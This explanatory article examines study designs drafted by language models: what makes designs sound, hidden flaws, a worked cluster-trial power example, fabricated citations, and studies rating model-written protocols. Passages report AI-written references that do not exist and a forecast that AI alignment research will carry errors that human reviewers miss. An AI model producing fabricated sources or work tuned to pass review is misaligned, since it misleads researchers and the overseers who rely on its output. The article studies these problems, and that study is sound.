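# Study designs written by large language models: why flawed ones look sound, and how to test them

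## What makes a study design sound, plausible or vetted

A study design is a plan for who or what researchers will compare, what they will measure and how they will analyse the results. They settle the design before the study begins and write it down in a document called a protocol. Funders, ethics committees, regulators and journal editors read protocols to decide whether a study should go ahead, often before any data exist that could expose a mistake. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now draft protocols for studies in fields such as medicine, social science and machine learning. A draft may have the layout, vocabulary and level of detail of an expert's work. These features don't show whether a study that followed the draft could answer its own question, which is harder to check.

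### The parts of a protocol

Clinical trials have the most developed conventions. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items for protocols of randomised trials, which assign treatments to participants by chance. Many of the items are administrative, such as version dates, funding and data sharing. Most of the scientific items have a counterpart in a survey experiment or a machine learning paper.

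A study design starts with the research question, because every other part has to help answer it. Eligibility criteria then define the population, which determines who may take part and so which people the result will apply to. Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, warn that results from an unusual group of patients may not carry over to routine care. The comparison is what the researchers test the new treatment against, such as a placebo, usual care or a rival method. Without a comparison, they couldn't distinguish patients cured by the treatment from patients who would have recovered anyway.

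The outcome is what the researchers measure. The SPIRIT checklist calls for the variable (such as systolic blood pressure), how it is expressed (such as change from the starting value) and the time point. The sample size is the number of participants, together with the assumptions behind it. The analysis plan specifies the statistical method, who is counted in each group and how missing data are handled. Fixing the outcome and analysis in advance stops researchers from seeing the data and then choosing whichever version looks best.

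An early, large observational study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors tried against COVID-19, found that hospital patients who received the drug survived more often. *Cardiometabolic Morbidity and Other Prognostic Factors for Mortality* points out that 77.1% of the patients on hydroxychloroquine had also received corticosteroids, compared with 36.5% of the comparison group, and steroids appear to improve survival by themselves. This is an example of confounding, where a difference between the groups other than the one under study could produce the result. Random allocation is the standard protection because it tends to balance the groups, even on characteristics that nobody measured.

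Bias is any error that pushes a result in one direction, however many people take part. Confounding is one source. Hróbjartsson and colleagues mention another, which arises when the clinicians who deliver one treatment in a trial are more skilled than those who deliver the other.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* tested the drug on patients outside hospital. Of the 190 people on hydroxychloroquine, 7 were admitted to hospital, compared with 6 of the 194 on usual care. The odds ratio was 1.04, close to no difference, but credible values ranged from 0.36 to 3.00, so the drug might have cut the odds of admission by nearly two thirds or tripled them. The trial had too few admissions, 13 in all, to distinguish between these possibilities.

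The false-positive rate is the share of tests that show an effect when none exists. Researchers commonly accept 5% for a single test. If they test twenty unrelated outcomes at that rate and the treatment does nothing, the chance that at least one outcome looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is a good reason to name the main outcome beforehand.

### Three properties of a design

A design is sound if carrying it out as written could answer its question. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same standard to machine learning proposals, asking whether the planned experiments could adequately test the hypothesis and support the intended conclusion. It leaves out novelty, presentation and whether the hypothesis proves correct. Journals that offer registered reports already work this way. Their reviewers judge the question and methods before the research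 takes place, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are (Henderson and Chambers, 2022, *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report*). *Decisions, decisions* lists the reviewers' questions, which include whether the experiments have enough power and adequate controls, and whether they will test the hypotheses at all.

A design is plausible if a competent reader would think it sound on an ordinary reading. Plausibility therefore depends on the reader as well as the design. A hidden flaw is a fault that makes a design unsound but leaves it plausible. Such a fault can be very small. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in machine learning proposals, and the median edit changed 2% of the text, or about twenty words in a proposal of typical length.

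A design is vetted if someone has checked it by a procedure that would probably have exposed a serious flaw had there been one. This definition adapts an idea from the philosophy of statistics. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo (2018) holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test "probably would have found flaws, were they present". Approval from a reviewer who approves nearly everything leaves a design unvetted, however distinguished the reviewer, because that reviewer would probably have approved a seriously flawed design too.

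Suppose that 30 of 100 drafts are unsound and that a reviewer approves all 70 sound ones. If the reviewer also approves half of the unsound drafts, 15 of the 85 approved designs are unsound, about 18%. If the reviewer instead catches 27 of the 30 unsound drafts, 3 of the 73 approved designs are unsound, about 4%. The false approval rate is the share of unsound designs that a reviewer calls sound, which is 50% in the first case and 10% in the second. A reviewer could bring this rate down to zero by rejecting everything, so we also need the false rejection rate, which is the share of sound designs that a reviewer calls unsound. Ho and colleagues call a false approval a "false positive", which is different from a false positive in a statistical test.

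### Complete, expert-level and correct

Completeness, the presence of every item a reader expects, is one of the virtues that people easily mistake for soundness. Hróbjartsson and colleagues state that the SPIRIT recommendations call for a transparent description of the planned trial but do not prescribe how to design it. A protocol can therefore follow the recommendations and still describe a study that cannot work.

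A trial in Thailand comes close to such a case. In *Effect of behavioral activation on time and frequency domain heart rate variability*, Saisanan Na Ayudhaya, Pityaratstian and colleagues (2022) studied a short therapy that encourages people to take up rewarding activities. The participants were 82 older adults with mild to moderate depressive symptoms. The researchers specified the exclusion criteria, the content of the weekly sessions, the model of pedometer, the hour of the heart recordings, four measurement points over nine months and two ways of handling missing data. The therapy group did better on several measures of heart rate variability.

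All 41 people in that group, however, came from one sub-district with its local hospital, and all 41 in the comparison group came from another. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, called the effect "completely confounded with the cluster effect", a cluster being a group of people who receive their treatment as a unit. The arithmetic is simple:

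observed difference = effect of the therapy + difference between the two places + chance variation between individuals

Recruiting more people in the same two places shrinks only the last term. To separate the first two, the researchers would have to know how much such places differ without any therapy, and they can't estimate that from one place per group. The degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for the estimate, equal the total number of clusters minus two, which here is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Twelve people in the comparison group had no schooling, against two in the therapy group. The researchers adjusted for education and employment, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured. Someone who reads only the abstract might miss the problem, because its wording suggests that the 82 participants were randomized individually.

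The paper was incomplete by SPIRIT's standard. The researchers registered the trial only afterwards, and the methods section refers to an earlier article for detail and contains no sample size calculation. Adding the missing detail and calculation would not have fixed the flaw. Jamshidi-Naeini and colleagues instead proposed relabeling the study a quasi-experiment and interpreting its results as associations, a more modest claim that the same data can support. Whether a design is sound therefore depends on the question it is meant to answer.

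A design is expert-level if raters score it like an expert's work, but a design can meet that standard and still be unsound. Specialists wrote the Thai paper and a medical journal published it. Jamshidi-Naeini, Pena and colleagues (2023), in *One Cluster per Condition Is Not a Valid Design in Cluster-Randomized Trials*, found the same fault in a published trial of exercise programmes that had five study groups and one kindergarten in each. The 2025 commentary *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake* describes it as a "fatal flaw" in another trial, of weight training among college women. These cases do not show how common the error is, only that expert authorship and peer review do not exclude it. Ho and colleagues took their unsound proposals from papers that researchers had submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and that reviewers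 had given low marks for soundness. Conversely, a beginner's clumsy two-page plan to assign each patient to a treatment by coin toss and count the deaths might earn poor marks and still answer its question.

The last confusion is between a sound design and a true hypothesis. *Effect of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2020) compared hydroxychloroquine with usual care among hospital patients in Britain. According to *Current COVID-19 treatments*, a literature review, 1,561 patients were randomly assigned to the drug and 3,155 to usual care, and within 28 days 27.0% of the first group and 25.0% of the second had died. The rate ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.23, which leaves little room for the drug to have prevented more than about 3% of deaths. The drug did not save hospital patients as hoped, but the design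 gave a clear answer. PRINCIPLE also found no clear effect on its main outcome, but its interval was so wide that the question stayed open. An unsound study can also have a true hypothesis. The Thai team may be right that behavioural activation improves heart rate variability in older people, but its trial could not show this.

### The argument for stress tests

If a human expert's study design can be plausible without being sound, so can a model's. Whether people should therefore check models' drafts differently depends on an argument with three premises.

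1. Language models write study designs that experts find plausible.
2. Some of these designs contain hidden flaws.
3. Ordinary review, by people or by models, misses many of those flaws.

Such designs therefore need stress tests as well as reading. A stress test is a procedure meant to make a design fail before anyone runs the study, for instance by applying the planned analysis to simulated data whose right answer is known.

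In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make a closely related argument about alignment research, the work of ensuring that AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They expect AI-produced research in that field to contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, even if the AI has no intention to deceive. Their reasons are that much of the work lacks clear criteria for success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. They grant that human research has such errors too, but expect those of AI systems to be harder to spot, partly because training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that human judges tend to overlook. They are making a forecast about one field and have not counted flaws in protocols.

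Premise 1 would be doubtful if experts who did not know who had written a design regularly rejected models' drafts at first reading. This would be true even if they rated the drafts highly for clarity or structure, because a reader can find a document clear and well organized and still see that the study will not work.

Premise 2 is about "some" designs, so a single flawed one would confirm it, and it is almost impossible to refute. It is more useful to ask how often the flaws occur. If checkers with a good record of catching serious flaws examined a large sample of plausible drafts and found almost none, the premise might still be true, but it would give nobody a reason to act. If they found flaws about as often as in protocols by human experts, the argument would still hold, but it would apply to protocols in general rather than to models in particular.

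The most direct evidence against premise 3 would come from planted-error experiments, in which researchers put known errors into a text and count how many the reviewers find. If a reviewer found nearly all of them, including the subtle ones, that would be strong evidence against the premise. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) provides some evidence against it, though limited, from a real error. Every model in the study recognised that the test data in a published machine learning paper were not independent of the training data, but the study covers only that paper, as its authors acknowledge. Such studies should also report the false rejection rate, which is how often reviewers reject sound designs, because a reviewer who objects to every design will always object to the flawed one.

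Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if stress tests catch flaws that reading misses and prevent failures serious enough to justify the effort of testing. Bowkis and colleagues observe that in most fields later research corrects what the first reviewers overlooked, but that alignment research lacks a safe way to learn from such failures. When a study takes an afternoon on a computer, running it may be the easiest way to test the design. But a clinical trial takes years, and if its design could never have answered the question, its participants bear the burdens of the trial for nothing.

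## The flaws that a careful reading can miss

Ebadian and colleagues sorted the flaws they planted in machine learning proposals into eight kinds. Most concern the logic of a comparison, so they also occur in medicine and social science.

### Eight kinds of flaw

The Thai trial of behavioural activation made a confounded comparison because the therapy and the place changed together. Machine learning researchers run into the same problem when they test a language model for bias by changing a patient's race in a question and checking whether the answer changes. *When Bias Tests Need a Baseline to Find Themselves*, an online summary of a preprint by Zihao Yang and colleagues, explains that the answer might have changed after any edit. The missing control is a set of edits unrelated to race.

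An unfair comparison gives one side an advantage, such as more tuning, more information or a more lenient scoring rule. A drug trial is unfair if patients on the new drug get its best dose and patients on the old one get too little for it to work. Unfair comparisons in machine learning can be harder to spot. Suppose a system classifies images in two stages, first detecting concepts such as "has wings" and then applying a small formula to them. The researchers compare it with an ordinary neural network that goes straight from image to label, but they allow the network only as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the formula has. The network has to do the work of both stages with only enough parameters for the second, so it will almost certainly perform worse.

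A comparison is degenerate if its design fixes the result in advance, usually because the two conditions amount to the same thing. A researcher might compare two ways of picking the best of several answers from a language model, but have the model write only one answer to each question. Both methods must then pick the same answer. A trial of reminder letters for cancer screening would be degenerate if the clinics in the comparison group already sent the same letters.

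A design has a blocked mechanism when it removes the situation in which the thing under test could help. A trial of mosquito nets against malaria would have this flaw if it ran only in months when hardly any mosquitoes bite. A test of a memory system for long documents would have it too if every document were short enough for the model to read whole. In both cases the researchers would probably find no benefit, but they would not know whether the nets or the memory system work when people need them.

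Measurement mismatch means that the metric or reference point does not fit the claim, even if researchers compute it correctly. A study of a school anti-bullying programme might count reports to teachers, which could rise because the programme taught pupils to speak up. In machine learning, many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers. If that judge favours long and confident answers, a new system can score higher without being more accurate. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) observes that researchers have extensively studied the choice of judge but have done much less work on what makes a grading rubric valid.

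An evaluation is circular if it uses the thing under test, or something derived from it, to decide whether that thing passed. A study of a blood test for heart attacks is circular if the cardiologists who made the reference diagnosis had already seen the blood test results. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes a case from machine learning, in which one model helps to build search systems and also grades them. The paper accepts that such a model improves the systems, since the gain holds up when people grade them, and objects only to using the model as the judge afterwards.

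Data leakage is the use of information that should not be available, such as test examples or future events. Ebadian and colleagues gave their human checkers a practice item in which the flawed proposal tunes a model's settings directly on the test data, which inflates the accuracy. Political scientists who forecast civil wars can also leak information by filling gaps in a country's records with averages that include the years they want to predict. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* reports that methodological errors made several peer-reviewed articles on civil war prediction irreproducible.

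The remaining kind of flaw is an unmet theoretical prerequisite, where an experiment relies on a theorem, bound or formula whose conditions do not hold. For example, researchers might apply an error bound that assumes independent test images to successive frames of one video, which are nearly identical. In medicine, a trial might randomise whole clinics but take its sample size from a formula that assumes independent patients.

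Of the 1,858 tampered proposals, 20.5% contain a confounded comparison, 7.8% an unmet theoretical prerequisite and 2.8% data leakage, and five other kinds of flaw make up the rest. These percentages describe planted flaws, and Ebadian and colleagues warn that nobody knows how often such flaws occur in real proposals. They also removed items that a set of models had solved, so kinds of flaw that models spot easily may be underrepresented. The figure for leakage would be especially misleading as an estimate of real errors, since *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* cites a survey that found leakage in hundreds of studies across several disciplines.

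### A trial of twenty clinics

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new way of organising care raises the share of patients with controlled blood pressure from 50% to 60%. They randomise 20 clinics, ten to each group, and recruit 50 patients in each clinic. In the sample size section, they write that 500 patients per group give about 89% power at the usual 5% significance level, which would be correct if they had randomised 1,000 individual patients.

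Patients of one clinic share doctors, routines and often a neighbourhood, so their outcomes tend to be alike. The intracluster correlation coefficient measures this likeness as the share of the total variation that lies between clinics. Even a small value, such as 0.05, can matter. A yes-or-no outcome with an average of 50% has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, of which differences between clinics account for 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. That is a standard deviation of about 0.11, or 11 percentage points. Even without any intervention, it would be ordinary for one clinic to control blood pressure in 39% of its patients and another in 61%. Differences between clinics are about as large as the effect the researchers hope to detect.

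To see what this does to the precision, add up the outcomes of the 50 patients in one clinic. If the patients were independent, the variance of the sum would be 50 times the variance of a single outcome, written σ². The correlation ρ adds a term ρσ² for each patient paired with each of the 49 others:

variance of the sum = 50σ² + 50 × 49 × ρσ² = 50σ² × (1 + 49ρ)

The factor in brackets is the design effect. For clusters of m patients the general formula is

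design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* credits this formula to Donner, Birkett and Buck and notes that it assumes clusters of constant size. Here it gives 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Dividing 1,000 by 3.45 gives an effective sample size of about 290, the number of independent patients who would provide the same information. According to *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, the effective sample size equals the number of patients when those in the same practice are no more alike than those in different practices. At the other extreme, where all patients in a practice are identical, it equals the number of practices, because a second patient from the same practice adds no information.

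The loss of power follows from the standard error, the typical distance between the observed difference and the true one. For 1,000 independent patients it is

√(0.5 × 0.5/500 + 0.6 × 0.4/500) ≈ 0.0313

The hoped-for difference of 0.10 is therefore 0.10/0.0313 ≈ 3.19 standard errors. At the 5% level, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is 0.10, observed differences, measured in standard errors, scatter around 3.19 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 89% of them exceed 1.96.

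The design effect multiplies the variance, so the standard error grows by a factor of √3.45 ≈ 1.857, from 0.0313 to 0.0581. The same difference of 0.10 is now 1.72 standard errors. If the new way of organising care works exactly as hoped, the observed difference will exceed 1.96 standard errors only about 41% of the time, so the trial will probably fail to detect the effect.

So far the researchers have made a mistake only in planning the size of the trial, and their analysis accounts for the grouping of patients by clinic. Suppose that their analysis also ignores this grouping and that the new way of organising care makes no difference. They will use the standard error for independent patients, which is too small by a factor of 1.857. A difference they calculate as 1.96 standard errors is really 1.96/1.857 ≈ 1.055 standard errors. Chance alone produces a difference at least that large, in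 either direction, about 29% of the time, although they would report a false-positive rate of 5%.

The result depends heavily on the correlation. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for educational programmes that researchers deliver to whole clinical sites. Over that range the same 20 clinics perform as follows:

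| Correlation within clinics | Design effect | Effective sample size | Power, if the analysis allows for clinics | False-positive rate, if the analysis ignores clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 89% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 671 | 74% | 11% |
| 0.02 | 1.98 | 505 | 62% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 290 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 5.90 | 169 | 26% | 42% |

The power figures are slightly too high because the calculation treats the standard error as known. With so few clinics, the researchers have to estimate it from little information and should use the t-distribution, which requires a larger test statistic for significance. This lowers the 41% power to about 37%. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests adding clusters to make up for the loss.

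Recruiting more patients at the same clinics would help little. However many each clinic recruits, the effective sample size stays below 20/0.05 = 400, so the power stays below about 52%. Restoring the planned power with 50 patients per clinic would take 1,000 × 3.45 = 3,450 patients, or about 70 clinics.

### What hides a flaw

Every sentence in the clinic protocol could be correct by itself. Researchers may randomise clinics, and 500 independent patients per group do give 89% power. A reader can find the fault only by comparing the sections on randomisation and sample size and asking whether both use the same unit. A reader who checks each section separately against what it should contain will find nothing wrong. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) treats the detection of faulty research logic as a core reviewing skill, and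 checking the clinic trial requires that skill.

A faulty choice is also hard to notice when it is standard practice elsewhere. Comparing two percentages with a simple test is routine in trials that randomise individuals, so a reader has little reason to question it. Researchers also do this where it is wrong. *Glycaemic control for patients with severe acute brain injury*, a protocol for a systematic review, states that researchers often fail to account for the correlation in cluster trials. Someone defending the clinic trial could therefore easily find published precedents. When Ebadian and colleagues examined the explanations of models that had preferred a tampered proposal, they found that some of the models treated common practice as evidence that a method was sound.

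Some drafts also justify their flawed choices. In the image example, the researchers might write that they limit the network's size "to keep the comparison fair". A larger network might indeed win through size alone, but they have matched theirs to only one stage of the rival system. The explanation may keep a reader from questioning the odd restriction. Ebadian and colleagues also found models repeating a tampered proposal's rationale as though it were evidence, and mistaking added detail for rigour. Their practice item for human checkers includes a similar decoy, the phrase "Following established best practices", which makes the proposal sound more rigorous without changing the experiment.

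The flaw in a single choice can be hidden in all three ways. The clinic protocol could also state that 50 patients per clinic "ensures that each site is well represented". Large clusters are common and the sentence is true, but a cluster size of 50 makes the design effect so large.

### Why fabricated references are easier to catch

Language models are notorious for citing papers that don't exist. Like a hidden flaw in a study design, a made-up reference looks right on an ordinary reading, but anyone can check the reference by looking it up.

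Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues did so with about 2.5 million biomedical papers in *Fabricated citations*, a 2026 research letter in The Lancet. The papers came from an open archive and were published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, the team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or one in 24,000, in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

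The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* explains that the team counted a reference as fabricated if its title did not appear in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. They used AI to set aside real papers with garbled or abbreviated titles. A reader could miss the fabrications because they had real researchers' names, plausible years and titles that suited the subject. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked did not exist, though all 18 closely matched the paper's narrow surgical topic.

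Practical Neurology notes that the audit team estimated how many flagged references were truly fabricated but not how many fabrications they missed, and that they left out references without a PubMed identifier. The team also could not establish what caused the fabrications. Language models are an obvious possible cause, but so are paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers.

The clinic trial would have 41% power even if all its references were genuine and all its figures correctly copied, so a clean reference list is weak evidence about the design. Looking up the references in a database would not reveal the low power. It would show only that the cited papers exist. A draft could cite a real article in support of a correlation of 0.01 when the article deals with a different outcome in a different kind of clinic, and someone would have to read the article to find out.

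### When experts disagree whether a choice is a flaw

Checkers with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs of proposals from Ebadian and colleagues' benchmark and judged 44 of the planted flaws doubtful or not flaws at all. The sample leaned towards pairs that strong models had got wrong, so the share would probably be lower across the whole benchmark. In most of the 44 cases, the checkers agreed that the edit changed the method but were not convinced that it made the experiment clearly worse. One wrote, "I think both are valid choices, and probably both should be reported".

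But this kind of disagreement may only mean that one side has overlooked something. Checkers preferred the tampered proposal in 73 of the 210 pairs before they learned which one it was. After reading a description of the flaw, they accepted it as real and serious in 46 of those 73. Some may have deferred to the description because it came from the people who ran the study. But many had probably missed the flaw, in which case their first preference was not evidence of a legitimate difference of opinion.

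Experts often disagree even when they have time to talk. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare pairs of AI safety proposals and discuss their disagreements before revising their scores. Agreement was an estimated 77%, counting only judgements that the researchers had made with strong confidence. These were preferences between proposals, which can differ for reasons other than soundness, so the figure doesn't measure how often experts disagree about flaws.

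The definition of soundness suggests that a design choice is a flaw if it leaves the study unable to answer its question, and a trade-off if it gives up something of value, such as precision or breadth, but the study could still answer it. One way to tell them apart is to write down the possible results before the study starts and ask what each would imply. If the researchers would have to draw the same conclusion whether the hypothesis was true or false, the choice is a flaw, whatever reasons they had for it. The screening trial in which both groups receive the same letters fails this test whatever its result. The clinic trial is less clear-cut, because it could still detect a large enough effect if the analysis allowed for the clinics. But the researchers asked about an improvement of ten percentage points, and for that question, failing to find a difference would mean very little.

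A physiotherapy trial for low back pain shows how much can depend on one assumption. *Correction*, an amendment to the trial's protocol, reports that the authors had planned to randomise individual patients, but changes in the host department made this impossible, so they randomised the physiotherapists instead. This sacrificed some information but allowed the trial to continue. The new sample size is more debatable. The authors began with a correlation of 0.05, which they describe as typical for primary care trials. They then estimated the correlation from the first 40 participants to complete follow-up, pooling the data of both groups. It was close to zero, so they settled on 0.01 and a final sample of 158.

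With an average of nine patients per physiotherapist, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.01 = 1.08. If they had kept 0.05, it would have been 1.40 and the trial would have needed about 205 people. A critic could object that 40 participants are too few to estimate such a small correlation, and that *Glycaemic control for patients with severe acute brain injury* plans to assume 0.1 when a trial reports no value. The authors could reply that their past trials had also found very small differences between therapists. Their clusters are also small. If the true value were 0.05, their 158 patients would be equivalent to about 113 independent ones instead of 146, a real loss but a much smaller one than in the clinic trial. Data from similar trials could narrow down the disputed value.

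When the correlation between people in the same group is unknown, researchers can at least show how their results change under different assumed values. *Differential associations of the timing and amount of social media use* surveyed medical and dental students at ten institutions in Pakistan, but the researchers had not recorded which student attended which institution, so they couldn't estimate the correlation or correct for it. Instead they recalculated their intervals for assumed correlations of 0.01 and 0.02, which cut the effective sample size to 269 and 213 and increased the standard errors by 16.4% and 30.7%. A finding that holds at both values does not depend on which of the two is right. But the researchers chose a favourable range. At 0.05, which the physiotherapy researchers call typical in primary care, the effective sample would shrink to about 131, and a reader who thinks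 that value is plausible for these students would need intervals recalculated for it.

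## How good the study designs written by language models are

Most of the flaws described so far came from human authors or were planted by researchers. Several teams have had models write study designs and then checked them. Most of these teams asked experts to rate the designs or compared them with existing ones, so their results bear more directly on premise 1, that experts find such designs plausible, than on premise 2, that some of them contain hidden flaws.

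### Trial designs compared with registered ones

*Large Language Models in Randomized Controlled Trials Design* (Jin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely a model could reproduce the designs of 20 real trials. Ten had published results in leading journals, and the other ten came from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo-Preview each trial's title, summary, phase, type of design, medical condition and intervention. The model had to supply the eligibility criteria, the sex and age of the participants, the treatment and control groups, and the outcomes with their time frames. A pharmacist and an anaesthetist compared its answers with the real designs. Agreement was 93% for the treatment and control groups, 88% for recruitment, 55% for eligibility criteria and 53% for outcomes.

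The 93% is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt had already named the intervention. In a trial of a new drug against placebo, that leaves the model little to guess about either group. "Recruitment" covered only sex and age, so an answer such as "adults of either sex" would fit many trials.

The model's training data may also have included some of the designs. Jin and colleagues chose trials published or registered after January 2024 because the training data ended in December 2023. But a large trial with results in early 2024 had usually been registered years earlier, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes their results harder to interpret.

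For eligibility, the researchers divided the number of matching criteria by the number the model listed. This penalises the model for adding a criterion but not for omitting one. If a real trial had twelve criteria and the model listed only four of them, it would score 100%, even if one of the missing criteria excluded patients for whom the drug is dangerous. The researchers did not ask for a sample size or an analysis plan, so they could not have caught a mistake like the one in the clinic trial.

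It is also unclear whether departing from the registered design is an error. Time frames counted as correct only if they matched exactly, so a model that proposed measuring blood pressure after 24 weeks would be marked wrong if the real trial measured it after 26, although either choice would probably be acceptable. The clinicians also scored the real and the model-written designs from 1 to 3 on six qualities, including safety, clinical accuracy and freedom from bias. Both kinds averaged above 2 on every quality and their scores were similar, which suggests that many of the differences were harmless. Jin and colleagues conclude that trial designers often have several acceptable options, and they report that the model avoided some safety and ethical problems in the registered designs. However, a three-point scale is crude, and the clinicians rated blind only for the ten trials without published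 results.

Some departures would matter more. If an antidepressant takes six weeks to act, a trial that measures mood after one week can't show whether the drug works, yet this would lower the agreement score no more than the change from 26 weeks to 24. A model that copied a flawed registered design would score 100%. The 55% and 53% therefore don't measure how often the model made mistakes, and the 93% doesn't show that its comparisons were sound.

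An earlier study, *From RAGs to riches* (Markey, El-Mansouri and colleagues, 2025), had GPT-4 write the eligibility and endpoint (outcome) sections of protocols for 14 diseases. The sections scored over 99% for medical terminology and over 80% for relevance, but just over 40% for "clinical thinking and logic". Despite its name, the last score measured how closely a section followed regulators' recommendations, a standard that doesn't depend on any single trial. For a tuberculosis trial, for example, GPT-4 proposed excluding patients with HIV, diabetes, liver disease or kidney disease. Under official guidance, trials should include patients with HIV, and the other three groups if feasible. A trial with these exclusions could still show whether the drug works in otherwise healthy people, but not whether it works in many of the patients doctors treat.

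The researchers then let GPT-4 search regulatory guidance, registered trials and scientific papers before it wrote. The score for clinical thinking and logic rose to about 80%. Eligibility sections improved from about 33% to 86%, and endpoint sections from about 50% to 73%. Much of the original problem was apparently that GPT-4 lacked information it could find by searching.

Markey and colleagues used GPT-4 itself for part of the scoring, and they had no human-written sections for comparison. They work for Boston Consulting Group, which funded the study and has begun to deploy such systems. They also scored each section separately, which, as they acknowledge, misses problems between sections, such as an outcome that doesn't suit the eligible patients. The clinic trial had this kind of problem, because its randomisation and sample size didn't match.

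### Complete proposals read by experts

In *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology*, Hauptman, Copley and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same instructions for writing a complete seven-page proposal on ultraviolet light treatment for psoriasis in patients with different skin colours. Six physicians with research experience scored these ten proposals and one by a human, without being told who had written which. Every physician gave the human proposal 5 out of 5 for both accuracy and comprehensiveness. The best model, ChatGPT-o1, averaged 3.5 for accuracy and 4.3 for comprehensiveness, and the worst, Llama 3.1, averaged 1.7 and 1.5. The ten models together averaged about 2.7 for accuracy and 2.5 for comprehensiveness.

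These scores are weak evidence against premise 1 because they measure little about design. "Accuracy" meant that the facts and references checked out, and "comprehensiveness" meant that the proposal had all the required sections, about thirty references and the right number of pages. ChatGPT-o3-mini scored 4.0 for comprehensiveness but 2.8 for accuracy, so a proposal could be nearly complete and still contain much that the physicians could not confirm.

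The physicians read the human proposal last. Hauptman and colleagues think this order made the physicians rate the models' proposals more generously, because they had not yet seen what those proposals lacked. But one human proposal can't represent human proposals in general, and this one may have been unusually good. The study appeared in January 2026, but its models date from 2024 and early 2025.

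In *Evaluating AI-generated Research Plans*, Dam and Glomann had ChatGPT and Gemini plan a social science study of whether Generation Z would give up convenience to benefit the environment. The plans included interview guidelines and survey questions. Eight experienced researchers evaluated the plans without knowing that an AI had written them, and found missing elements. This also counts somewhat against premise 1, but Dam and Glomann tested only one topic and two models, so their result can't show how often experts would object.

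### Research ideas before and after execution

The best evidence for premise 1 comes from research on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with text. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers to write one proposal each and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. All proposals followed one template, with a problem, a method and a step-by-step experiment plan, and the team had a language model rewrite them all in the same style. In a small check, experts trying to tell the model's proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

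The model produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them to choose the best. In 298 blind reviews by 79 researchers, the chosen ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ideas. The model's ideas also scored slightly higher on expected effectiveness (5.47 against 5.13) and overall (4.85 against 4.68), and slightly lower on feasibility, but these differences were not statistically significant. The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their ideas only in the top 43% of their past ideas.

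Experts who could not tell who had written a proposal liked the model's proposals at least as much as their colleagues'. But Si and colleagues did not ask them whether the designs were sound. The overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When the team split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked near the top and bottom, agreement was 56%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

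Even so, the reviewers noticed faults in some of the model's experiment plans. One plan treated a collection of statements as a set of questions and answers. Others left out an obvious rival method, or assumed that a language model can reliably recognise its own false claims. Anyone who knew the field could find such faults by reading the plans.

To find out what reading had missed, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out some of the ideas. They randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones to 43 researchers, who spent about 100 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas had come from, scored the finished projects. The average scores on a scale of 1 to 10 were:

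| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
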